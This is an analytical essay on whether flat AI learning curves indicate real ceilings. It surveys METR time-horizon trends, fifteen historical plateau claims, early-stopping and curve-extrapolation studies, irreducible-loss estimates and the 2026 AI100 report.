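The eight candidates did not include an S-curve, and five of them could only accelerate. Still, an S-curve always bends below a straight line on the logarithmic plot, so horizons that bend above the line can't support an S-curve for the whole period. Epoch's result is consistent with Ge and colleagues' view that reasoning models drove the recent growth, but it doesn't show how long that growth will last. The fourth measure, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

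The overall record also combines models from different companies. As nostalgebraist argued, OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, about a year apart. The S-curve failed even for OpenAI, which made 11 of Ge and colleagues' 15 models, while Anthropic made three. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, also passed the ceiling, with a horizon that METR estimated at about 6.6 hours. If each company sped up by adopting large-scale RL, the increase may be a single gain that later runs out, which is close to what Ge and colleagues suspected. Outsiders can't easily settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

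The date of a change in trend also depends on the measure. OpenAI's loss broke from its trend in 2026, but according to Techkoll two capability measures, the ECI and the MCI, did not. An inflection point fitted to one of these series may not appear in the others.

### Horizons in real work

METR extended its own chart in November 2026 with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results, and its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models are weaker at tasks that need judgment. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, and models were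 worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can apply RL more easily where a program can check the answer, so an exponential curve for checkable tasks may be a poor guide to progress on other tasks.

The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that the gap is already large. He compares horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on their own employees' work with horizons inferred from ECI scores, both at 80% success. For the same models, the inferred horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. For the best model of early September, the inferred horizon was 26.7 hours, while the companies' figures work out to about 12 and 9 minutes.

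A constant ratio of 33 would lower the whole curve without changing its doubling time, so these numbers alone are not evidence of a plateau. Naam also found more direct evidence about the trend: OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. That finding rests on four months of data from one company, and the horizons used for comparison are estimates.

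Some real requests may also be impossible for anyone, which would shorten a model's 80% horizon. The model in the earlier example has a one-hour horizon at 50% success and a 15-minute horizon at 80%. If a tenth of the requests were impossible, it would need to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon would fall to about 7.5 minutes. If more than a fifth were impossible, no model could reach 80%. Impossible requests could therefore fairly easily account for a factor of two, but they would have to make up almost a fifth of the work to account for a factor of 33.

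## How often the readings were wrong

Ge and colleagues' S-curve had failed before their paper came out, but other ceiling readings lasted longer, and a few still stand. The table lists, roughly by date, fifteen cases in which a person or group took a curve as a sign that a system, a method or a whole field was at or near a limit.

"Yes" under "conditional ceiling" means the recipe behind the curve was near its limit. "No" under "absolute ceiling" means some other recipe has done better. The cause "training" covers the whole training procedure, including optimization.

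| Reading | Horizontal axis | Main cause | Flat? | Conditional ceiling? | Absolute ceiling? | Reading failed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess search: Chinook's programmers, 1990s | Search depth | Architecture | No, gains shrank | No | No | A few years |
| Perfect chess rated 3571: Regan and colleagues, 2011 | Error per move | The game | No | Not claimed | Exists, level unknown | Unsettled |
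| CIFAR-10 scores: Karpathy, 2011 | Date | Architecture | Unclear | Untested | No | 4 years at most |
| Data for object detection: Zhu and colleagues, 2012 | Training examples | Architecture | Nearly | Yes | No | 1 year |
| Go programs: Coulom, 2014 | Date | Architecture | Probably | Untested | No | 2 years |
| Word in Context: GPT-3's developers, 2020 | Model size | Unclear | Yes | No | No | 2 years |
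| Hex: Jones, 2021 | Compute | The game | Yes | Yes | Yes | Holds |
| Image pretraining: Abnar and colleagues, 2021 | Accuracy in pretraining | Data | Yes | Yes | No | Holds |
| Inverse scaling: McKenzie and colleagues, 2023 | Model size | Disputed | No, scores fell | No on 7 of 11 tasks | Open | Before publication, in part |
| Larger networks for robot control: RL researchers in general, until 2024 | Model size | Training | Yes | Yes | No | Holds for the old methods |
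| ARC puzzles: many commentators, 2024 | Date | Training | Yes | Yes | No | Under 1 year |
| Pretraining: Sutskever, 2024 | Date | Training | Yes | No | No | About 15 months |
| RL for language models: Yue and colleagues, 2025 | Training steps | Training | Yes | For some recipes | No | 1 month, in part |
| Time horizons: Ge and colleagues, 2026 | Date | None, still rising | No | No | No | Before publication |
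| Chess engines below 4000: Friedel, 2026 | Date | The game | No | Not claimed | Exists, level unknown | Unsettled |

Eight readings failed, three hold, two were partly right and two are unsettled. A more lenient count would move two of the failures, leaving six that failed and five that hold. Zhu and colleagues' reading failed only in their 2012 summary, not in their full paper, and the ARC commentators' reading failed only in its broader claim about language models.

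Nine of the curves were flat or nearly flat. Of the eleven readings with a verdict on the conditional ceiling, the recipe was near its limit in five, partly in two, and not in four. Hex is the only case in which the plateau was at the known limit of the task itself. Most readers of the curves never claimed an absolute ceiling, so a "no" in the absolute-ceiling column does not necessarily mean the reader was wrong.

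Six readings used a curve plotted against calendar date. Five failed, and Friedel's is unsettled. The next point on such a curve may come from a method that produced none of the earlier points. Readings based on experiments that varied a resource, such as data or network size, did better and account for four of the five confirmed conditional ceilings.

All four readings were wrong where the architecture caused the plateau. Of the four where training caused it, two were wrong, one was partly right, and one holds for the old methods. None of the three readings based on the rules of a game has been proved wrong, although only Jones had a perfect player to check against. No plateau in the table was caused mainly by a faulty test. The best-known plateau of that kind, on ImageNet, is left out because it was described as a plateau and not a limit.

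### Why the count is not a rate

Eight of the fifteen ceiling claims failed, or 53%, but the next claim doesn't necessarily have the same chance of failing, because the fifteen are a selected sample. Developers abandon training runs because of flat curves every day, and those who are right to do so have nothing to publish. Failed claims are also more likely to be retold, especially if a famous person made them.

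Selection of this kind can distort a count badly. Suppose people make 1,000 ceiling readings and 100 of them are wrong. If one in ten wrong readings becomes well known, but only one in a hundred right readings does, the record will contain ten wrong readings and nine right ones. The failure rate in the record will be 53%, the same as in the table, when the true rate is 10%. The numbers in this example are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

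Two of the claims, on robot control and the ARC puzzles, have no clear author. Anyone who retells such a claim has to choose how strongly to state it, and a stronger version is easier to refute.

Readings also tend to move from "unsettled" to "wrong" over time, because a better system can refute the claim that nothing will do better, but no later result can confirm it, except in a game with a known perfect player. Someone counting at the end of 2025 would probably have listed Sutskever's reading as holding, because the steep fall in OpenAI's loss began only in early 2026. The verdicts on the newest readings could change in the same way.

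The rows are not independent either. Four of them concern the language models of 2024 to 2026, and large-scale RL changed the outcome in most of those, so they count as fewer than four separate observations.

### Stopping a training run too early

A fairer test would apply a stopping rule to many training runs and let each one continue to see what the rule missed. Prechelt did this in *Early Stopping* (1998), applying 14 rules to each of 1,296 runs of small neural networks on 12 practical problems, such as classifying types of glass.

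The rules use the validation error, the error on examples kept out of training. One family stops the run when this error exceeds its lowest value so far by a set percentage. With a threshold of 2%, a run whose best error was 9.40 stops once the error passes 9.59. A second family stops the run when the error has risen over several successive blocks of five epochs. The third divides the rise in validation error by the recent progress on the training examples, so a run that is still learning quickly continues longer.

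In one of Prechelt's runs, the validation error had 16 local minima before severe overfitting began at about epoch 400, unlike the smooth curve with a single minimum that textbooks draw. The lowest was at epoch 205. Training to epoch 400 instead of stopping soon after the first deep minimum, at epoch 45, took about seven times as long and lowered the error by 1.1%.

The table shows four of the 14 rules, from fastest to slowest. The last column is the share of runs in which the rule found the lowest validation error that any of the 14 found.

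| Rule | Training time (second rule = 1) | Test error above that of the run's best rule | Runs with the best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two successive rises | 0.77 | 5.5% | 59% |
| 2% above the lowest error | 1.00 | 3.4% | 72% |
| Six successive rises | 2.38 | 1.2% | 74% |
| Rise relative to progress, highest threshold | 3.10 | 0.9% | 80% |

The fastest rule stopped too early in about 41% of runs, but this usually made the test error only slightly higher. The slowest rule took about four times as much training as the fastest and reduced the test error by about 4%. Prechelt recommended fast rules unless such a small improvement is worth the extra training time.

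These figures probably understate how often a run could have improved further. The "best" result is the best one reached before the last of the 14 rules stopped, so later improvements aren't counted. The rules based on rising error would almost certainly have ended Power and colleagues' grokking run long before it succeeded. Prechelt's networks were also tiny by current standards, with at most 32 hidden units and a few thousand examples, and he expected his findings to hold only for roughly similar tasks.

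### How regular learning curves are

Most methods for predicting the end of a learning curve assume that it is well behaved, which usually means that the error curve is monotone (more data never raises the error) and convex (each further example helps less than the one before). Mohr and van Rijn regard exceptions as rare among curves plotted against the number of examples. Mohr, Viering and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *LCDB 1.0* (2023) from the curves of 20 learning algorithms on 246 datasets.

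Yan, Mohr and Viering (*LCDB 1.1*, 2025) found that this was too optimistic. They measured each curve at four times as many training-set sizes, compared every pair of sizes instead of only neighbours, and counted an irregularity only if it was statistically significant. On 72 carefully chosen datasets, 9.9% of curves were not monotone, 11.5% were not convex, and 14.9% failed at least one of these conditions. The same test gives 8.1% for the older database.

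In 5.0% of the curves the error rose to a peak and then fell again. The test could produce that many false alarms in the worst case, so this figure is weak evidence by itself. In 6.1% the error got worse with more data and did not recover within the measured range, though it might have recovered on longer curves.

A few algorithms produced most of the irregular curves. On a larger set of 265 datasets, 74.3% of curves were irregular for TabNet, a neural network for tabular data, 58.1% for one type of support vector machine and 37.7% for linear discriminant analysis, a classical statistical method. The share was 1.5% for decision trees and CatBoost, which combines many trees. TabNet's irregular curves mostly show a sudden improvement, the pattern most likely to mislead someone who gives up on a flat curve. Yan and colleagues suspect that TabNet's default settings don't suit small datasets.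 They used default settings for every algorithm, so tuning might remove some of the irregularities. Rescaling the inputs rarely did.

Irregular curves are also harder to fit with a formula. When Yan and colleagues fitted a power law with a floor, the typical squared error was more than ten times larger on non-monotone curves than on monotone ones, and also more than ten times larger on non-convex curves than on convex ones. They measured the error on the points used for the fit, so it does not directly show how much worse a forecast would be, but a formula that fits the known part of a curve poorly is unlikely to predict the rest well.

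### Predicting where a curve will end

Anyone who takes a plateau for a ceiling predicts that the curve will stay at its last value. Mohr and colleagues compared this flat forecast with 15 fitted formulas, ranking all 16 by how closely they predicted the score at the largest training size. With the first 5% of the data, the flat forecast had the seventh-best average rank. The best formula, a four-parameter power law, had an average rank of 6.5, only slightly better than the flat forecast's 7.3. With 80% of the data, the flat forecast beat all 15 formulas.

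Reading a curve as finished is therefore likely to be right when most of it is visible. Mohr and colleagues knew what share they could see because each dataset had a fixed size. Someone watching progress in chess engines or language models doesn't know whether they have seen 5% of the curve or 80%.

Developers often try hundreds of settings for one network, so they want to predict how each run will end and abandon the poor ones early. Domhan, Springenberg and Hutter (2015) automated this decision in *Speeding up Automatic Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Neural Networks by Extrapolation of Learning Curves*. Their program fits a weighted mixture of 11 formulas to the start of a run, estimates the chance that the run will end above the best score so far, and stops the run if that chance is below 5%.

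Early stopping roughly halved search time, from 40 hours to 18 in one experiment, and the best networks were about as good as before. On CIFAR-10, the test error was 17.20% with early stopping and 17.47% without. Domhan and colleagues did not count the stopped runs that would have gone on to win. The similar results suggest that such mistakes did little harm, but a search over 100 or more settings can tolerate many wrong verdicts because only one good run has to survive, a safeguard that a claim about a whole method lacks.

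In an earlier version of this work, Domhan, Springenberg and Hutter (2014) found that a standard way of averaging the formulas often gave too much weight to a single imperfect one.

In *Accelerating Neural Architecture Search Using Performance Prediction* (2017), Baker, Gupta and colleagues trained 630 randomly designed networks on CIFAR-10 and predicted each one's final accuracy from the first quarter of its learning curve. They compared the predictions with the finished runs using *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predicting the average final accuracy every time. Domhan and colleagues' method scored 0.48 after Baker and colleagues removed its most extreme errors. With those errors included, it scored below zero, which is worse than predicting the average every time.

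That was a favourable test, because the learning rate fell smoothly, as the 11 formulas assume. None of them allows for the sudden jump that can follow when developers cut the rate in steps, as He and colleagues did, so a forecast made just before a cut is likely to put the final level too low.

Baker and colleagues' own method scored 0.95. It assumes no particular curve shape and learns from 100 finished runs of similar networks how early scores relate to final ones. It also worked fairly well when the finished runs came from shallower networks than the ones it had to predict, with an *R*² of 0.81 to 0.85. So the early part of a curve can be very informative when there are finished runs of similar systems to compare it with, but for a record-setting system there may be none.

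Adriaensen, Rakotoarison and colleagues, in *Efficient Bayesian Learning Curve Extrapolation using Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2023), tested a newer method on 20,000 real curves from 53 datasets. It made the search for good settings two to six times faster on 45 of the 53 datasets. They note that some curves are chaotic and inherently hard to predict. Neither their method nor Domhan and colleagues' can forecast a run that collapses completely, because both rule out any curve that ends no higher than it began.

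### Forecasts that missed a real plateau

Every reading in the table predicted a limit, so the table can't show the opposite mistake of forecasting continued progress when a plateau was coming. Outside the table, for example, Kornblith and colleagues drew a straight line between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on other tasks, but the relationship flattens over a wider range. Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law with a ceiling of 100% to an RL run that levelled off near 64%.

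Industry leaders gave a more public example when they promised, until late 2024, that scaling would keep producing gains. OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly fell between GPT-4 and o3. The models improved anyway because of RL, so the leaders were wrong about pretraining for that period but could still say that progress had continued. Optimistic forecasts often fail without a clear refutation like this, because when results fall further behind a forecast of steady growth, the forecaster can always say that the next model will catch up, whereas a ceiling claim is refuted as soon as a system passes the ceiling.

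*How Much More Data Do I Need?* (Lucas, Acuna and colleagues, 2022) tested how well four formulas could estimate the number of ImageNet photographs a network needs to reach 67% accuracy. The true number was 900,000, and it fitted the formulas to scores from up to 600,000. Their predictions of the accuracy at 900,000 photographs were off by only one to six points, but their estimates of the number of photographs needed were off by 120,000 to 310,000. In the worst case, a developer who relied on the formula would have collected 34% too few.

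Where a learning curve is nearly flat, a small error in the predicted score becomes a large error in the estimate of how much data is needed. Suppose a classifier's error rate halves with every tenfold increase in data, and a formula predicts 5% at a million examples when the true rate is 5.5%. Reaching 5% then takes about 1.37 million examples, 37% more than predicted.

Forecasts fitted to only a tenth of ImageNet were much worse. The power law was typically off by about 24 points of accuracy, and the best of the four formulas by about three.

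Lucas and colleagues found that each formula almost always erred in the same direction, whatever the dataset, so the choice of formula may determine whether a forecast is too optimistic or too pessimistic. The power law and two others tended to be too optimistic, and the remaining one, based on the arctangent, too pessimistic. They suggest using an optimistic formula and a pessimistic one together to roughly bracket the amount of data needed. They also recommend collecting the data in up to five rounds and refitting the curve after each one.

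## What evidence should support a ceiling claim

Refitting a learning curve as new data arrive will eventually reveal a bad forecast, but it does not show why the curve went flat. Anyone claiming a ceiling needs to know why, because developers have been able to remove most of the causes described so far. The table lists each cause with a test that would rule it out and a case that shows why the test is worth running.

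| Test | What it rules out | Case |
|---|---|---|
| State the recipe and the axis | Mistaking one recipe's limit for a limit of the field | Zhu and colleagues' 2012 summary did not specify its models, and R-CNN overturned it within about a year |
| Lower the learning rate or change the schedule | An optimization problem | The error of He and colleagues' ResNets fell steeply after each cut |
| Enlarge the model with the data fixed, then the data with the model fixed | A shortage of one or the other | Chinchilla beat Gopher with a smaller model and more text |
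| Audit the errors left on the test | A faulty answer key | Nearly half of the top models' supposed ImageNet mistakes were not mistakes |
| Look for progress inside the model | A run that is still learning | Nanda and colleagues' network built its final method during 8,000 flat epochs |
| Use a measure with no upper bound | A test that is too easy | The Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising as single tests saturated |
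| Check that developers were scaling the recipe | A pause in scaling | OpenAI's pretraining loss barely moved between GPT-4 and o3, then fell quickly |
| Publish a dated, numerical prediction | A claim that cannot fail | Khatri and colleagues forecast the second half of a long RL run |

Writing down the recipe and the axis takes almost no effort and makes clear what would refute a ceiling claim. For example, after AlphaGo Zero's first run, its 20-block network may have reached its ceiling, but self-play had not.

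If cutting the learning rate lowers the loss, the old rate was keeping it high. If the loss stays flat, the test is much less informative, because a lower rate also slows the escape from a saddle point. A safer test is to save a copy of the model at the plateau and continue training from it twice, once with a lower rate and once with the old rate for several times as many steps.

Changing model size and training data separately shows which one limits performance more. By the formula in the Chinchilla paper, doubling Gopher's parameters would have lowered its loss by about 0.011, while doubling its training text would have lowered it by about 0.044. If neither change helps alone, making both together is still worth trying, because a model's advantage may appear only with more data, as the Vision Transformer's did.

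An audit should sample the remaining errors at random and hide from the reviewers which model made them. If 45 of 100 sampled errors are due to faults in the test, the 95% interval for that share is about 35% to 55%, so even a small audit can show that the test causes much of the gap to a perfect score. Reviewers should also check some answers marked right, because a model can get credit for repeating mistakes in the key.

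If a measurement of the network's internals changes during a plateau, the run is not finished. A measurement that stays constant is only weak evidence of a ceiling, because it may be the wrong one. Nanda and colleagues knew what to measure only after they had analysed the finished network. A scale with no upper limit helps only if the test includes items hard enough to measure further progress. METR's time horizon has no upper limit in principle, but its tasks stopped at about 30 hours.

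Outsiders can't run most of these tests on a commercial model. They can't change its learning rate or size, and they rarely see results plotted against compute, which would show whether anyone was scaling the recipe. They can still audit a public benchmark, choose a better measure and publish a prediction.

### Bounds that do not come from the curve

Passing every test in the table makes a ceiling more likely but doesn't prove it, since a change that nobody has tried may still improve the result. The strongest evidence is an independent bound, which comes from the task itself and applies to every recipe. Jones had one in Hex because MoHex plays perfectly on small boards.

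Label noise can also set an absolute ceiling, but only if the errors are unpredictable. If someone flips a random 10% of the answers in the answer key to a yes-or-no test, no program can expect to score above 90%, because nothing in the questions reveals which answers changed. The errors in ImageNet's labels are not random in this way, so a program that has learned the labellers' habits can repeat some of them and be marked correct.

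For models that predict text, the bound is the irreducible loss. In a text that records tosses of a biased coin, which lands heads 90% of the time, a model that gives heads a probability of 90% has an average loss of 0.325 nats per toss. This is the entropy of the text, and no model can do better in the long run. A model that gives heads a probability of 80% has a loss of 0.362. Better training could remove the extra 0.037, which is the reducible loss.

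The coin's entropy follows from its odds, but nobody knows the true odds of the next word in English. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, tried to estimate the irreducible loss of several kinds of data from learning curves. They trained transformers of many sizes and fitted

loss = *L*∞ + (*x*₀/*x*)^α

where *x* is either the model's size or its training compute, and *L*∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited *x*. The other two numbers set the position and steepness of the curve.

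| Data | Floor fitted against model size | Floor fitted against compute |
|---|---|---|
| Images, 8×8 pixels | 3.12 | 3.13 |
| Images, 16×16 pixels | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| Images, 32×32 pixels | 2.20 | 2.21 |
| Video | 1.01 | 0.95 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Language | none | none |

For plain images, the two fits agree closely. For mathematics, one floor is twice the other, though Henighan and colleagues note that a training setting, weight decay, may have distorted the fit against compute. For language, they used the losses of the GPT-3 models, which followed a power law with no floor. They concluded that even the largest models did not yet allow a meaningful estimate of a floor.

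The image models had come much closer to their floor. The fitted formula puts a model with a billion parameters only 0.02 above the floor of 3.12 for the smallest images. The formula for language gives a loss of about 1.60 for a model with 175 billion parameters, but the fit does not show how much of that loss is irreducible.

Even the image floors equal the entropy of the images only if a transformer of unlimited size, trained on unlimited data, would model the images exactly. Otherwise *L*∞ is a conditional ceiling for transformers, and another architecture could reach a lower loss. A floor in the loss also need not limit performance on other tasks. When Henighan and colleagues fine-tuned their image models to classify ImageNet photographs, classification kept improving with model size even after the loss on predicting images had almost stopped falling. The models that achieved the last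 small reductions in loss had apparently learned more useful information about what the pictures show.

### Newer estimates for text

*A quick note on AI scaling asymptotes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the Chinchilla paper, unlike Henighan and colleagues, gives a floor for language loss. The floor was 1.69, and a later refit raised it to about 1.82.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, studied how the floor depends on context. A model can predict the next token better when it sees more of the preceding text, so each context length of *n* tokens has its own floor, *H*ₙ. Estimating *H*ₙ by counting what follows each possible context would take far too much text, so they trained small transformers on short stories written by OpenAI's models and on Wikipedia articles, then measured the loss at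 each context length. The expected loss cannot be below *H*ₙ, so each measurement is an upper bound. At short contexts the bounds converged as the training text grew, and on the stories three types of transformer gave consistent results.

Suppose the gap between *H*ₙ and the final floor, *H*∞, shrinks as *n*^(−γ). With γ estimated at 0.325 for the stories and 0.265 for Wikipedia, ten times as much context would remove 53% of the remaining gap in the stories and 46% in Wikipedia.

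To connect this with training data, they measured how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them, which they took to be *n*^(−β). More training text lets a model detect fainter correlations and therefore use tokens from further back. If β were 1, a hundred times as much text would let a model look ten times as far back. With *P* training tokens, the gap between the loss and *H*∞ should then shrink as

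*P*^(−γ/(2β))

This prediction closely matched the learning curves of the trained transformers. It is a useful check because neither γ nor β comes from fitting the curve of loss against data. However, it gives only the slope of that curve, and a ceiling claim needs the level.

A trained model's loss also gives only an upper bound on the irreducible loss, while a ceiling claim needs a lower bound. OpenAI's unreleased model had a loss of 0.732, so the irreducible loss of OpenAI's test code is no higher than that, give or take sampling error, but it could be 0.70 or 0.30.

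### Why a fitted floor is weak evidence

Fitting a formula that includes a floor produces an estimate of the floor even when the data hardly constrain it. The table shows three invented curves of loss against relative model size, *x*. The first two have floors of 0.5 and 1.0, and the third has none.

| Relative model size, *x* | 0.5 + 2.5*x*^(−0.1) | 1.0 + 2.0*x*^(−0.129) | 3*x*^(−0.0816) |
|---|---|---|---|
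| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 2.49 | 2.49 | 2.49 |
| 100 | 2.08 | 2.10 | 2.06 |
| 1,000 | 1.75 | 1.82 | 1.71 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.13 | 1.34 | 0.97 |

Someone with models of sizes 1 and 10 can't distinguish the curves. At size 100, the first two curves differ by about 0.03, or 1.3% of the loss. A learning-rate schedule that suits the largest model slightly less well than the others could easily produce an error of that size, which would move the fitted floor from 0.5 to 1.0. Yet the curves predict very different losses for a very large model.

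More points help, but mainly when the largest models are already close to the floor, as they were for tiny images in Henighan and colleagues' work. A fitted floor far below the lowest measured loss is an extrapolation and should be treated as cautiously as Regan and colleagues' rating for perfect chess. An analyst who reports one should at least refit the curve with the floor fixed at several other values, including zero, and show how much worse each fit is.

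### The AI100 report of November 2026

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), run from Stanford University, asks a panel of experts every five years to assess the state of the field. *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) describes the study's third report, which a 12-member panel chaired by the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge published on 10 November.

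The AI100 panel credits the main advances in generative AI since 2021 to scaling, meaning the use of ever more compute and data (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*). It adds that scaling "is running into data and compute constraints", which shifts the frontier toward reasoning and toward compute spent while a model answers. In Constantin's account, the panel expects progress to come from "smarter algorithms", smaller models and longer reasoning, because good new data are becoming scarce and the largest models have become too expensive to train.

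This claim is narrower than Constantin's headline suggests. The panel describes limits on what developers can put into training, but does not assert that models have stopped responding to those inputs. Nor does it forecast a general slowdown. It concludes that, if the current pace holds, the next five years should surprise people as much as the last five. In his talk about the report, Wooldridge was to ask why the field's insiders had underestimated how far scaling would go, according to Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026).

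The conclusion on scaling only partly meets one test for a ceiling claim, because it specifies a very broad recipe and no measure of performance. The tests of learning rates, model size and answer keys don't apply, because the conclusion doesn't rest on a flat curve. The most important check here is whether developers were scaling the recipe, and it counts against reading the conclusion as a ceiling. If developers can't get more data or afford more compute, they aren't scaling the recipe, so a flat curve would show nothing about what the recipe could do with more of either.

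The evidence on the two constraints, compute and fresh text, is mixed. Sevilla and his colleagues estimate that training runs in 2030 could be about 2,000 times larger than 10²⁶ operations, and Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ for most of its 2026 models. This suggests that developers have not run out of compute, but it is compatible with the panel's point about cost. Sutskever argued in 2024 that fresh text was running short, which is plausible. But OpenAI's pretraining loss still fell quickly in 2026, probably in part because of smarter algorithms.

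The conclusion contains no date or number by which anyone could judge it. A panel member who thinks pretraining is nearly exhausted could predict that OpenAI's loss on its test code will still be above 0.70 at the end of 2027. From 0.732 in November 2026, the loss would fall to about 0.71 by then at the slow rate of 2022 to early 2026, to about 0.67 at the average rate since GPT-3.5, and to about 0.56 at the recent rate. Only the slow rate would leave it above 0.70, so the result would distinguish a return to that rate from the other two.

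### Whether the standard is too strict

One objection to this standard is that no ceiling claim could ever meet it, since there is always another recipe to try. That is probably true at present for an absolute ceiling on AI progress as a whole, because nobody has a perfect player or a known entropy to compare with. Nobody knows where such a ceiling lies, so a standard that let someone establish one would be faulty.

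Narrower ceiling claims can meet the standard of evidence. Jones's did for Hex on small boards, Zhu and colleagues' for mixtures of templates, and Abnar and colleagues' for the kind of image pretraining they studied. Zhu's and Abnar's groups compared different amounts of data and different models instead of relying on a single flat curve. None of these researchers had to rule out every possible recipe, because their claims covered only a few.

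Many practical decisions don't require knowing whether a method has reached its ceiling. A company deciding whether to extend a training run only needs to know whether the likely gain is worth the cost, and it can be right to stop a run that would have improved. It becomes a problem when someone reports that decision as a finding about what the method can do.

A forecast that progress will continue also needs evidence. In the table above, the curve with no floor fits the first two points only as well as the others do, so a trend that has not bent yet may still bend. *Direct Approach*, published by the research group Epoch AI, notes that power laws for the loss have persisted over many orders of magnitude. That is good evidence that one more tenfold increase in compute will help about as much as the last one did, but weak evidence that the next six will.

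The forecaster should name the recipe, explain where its compute and data will come from, and give a date and a number that would show the forecast to be wrong. "The next model will be better" includes none of these. The forecaster should also state how much compute the gains would take. In Henighan and colleagues' fit for language, the loss falls as compute^(−0.048), so halving it would take about 1.9 million times as much compute. A forecast that the curve will never flatten could therefore be correct even if nobody will pay for the further gains.
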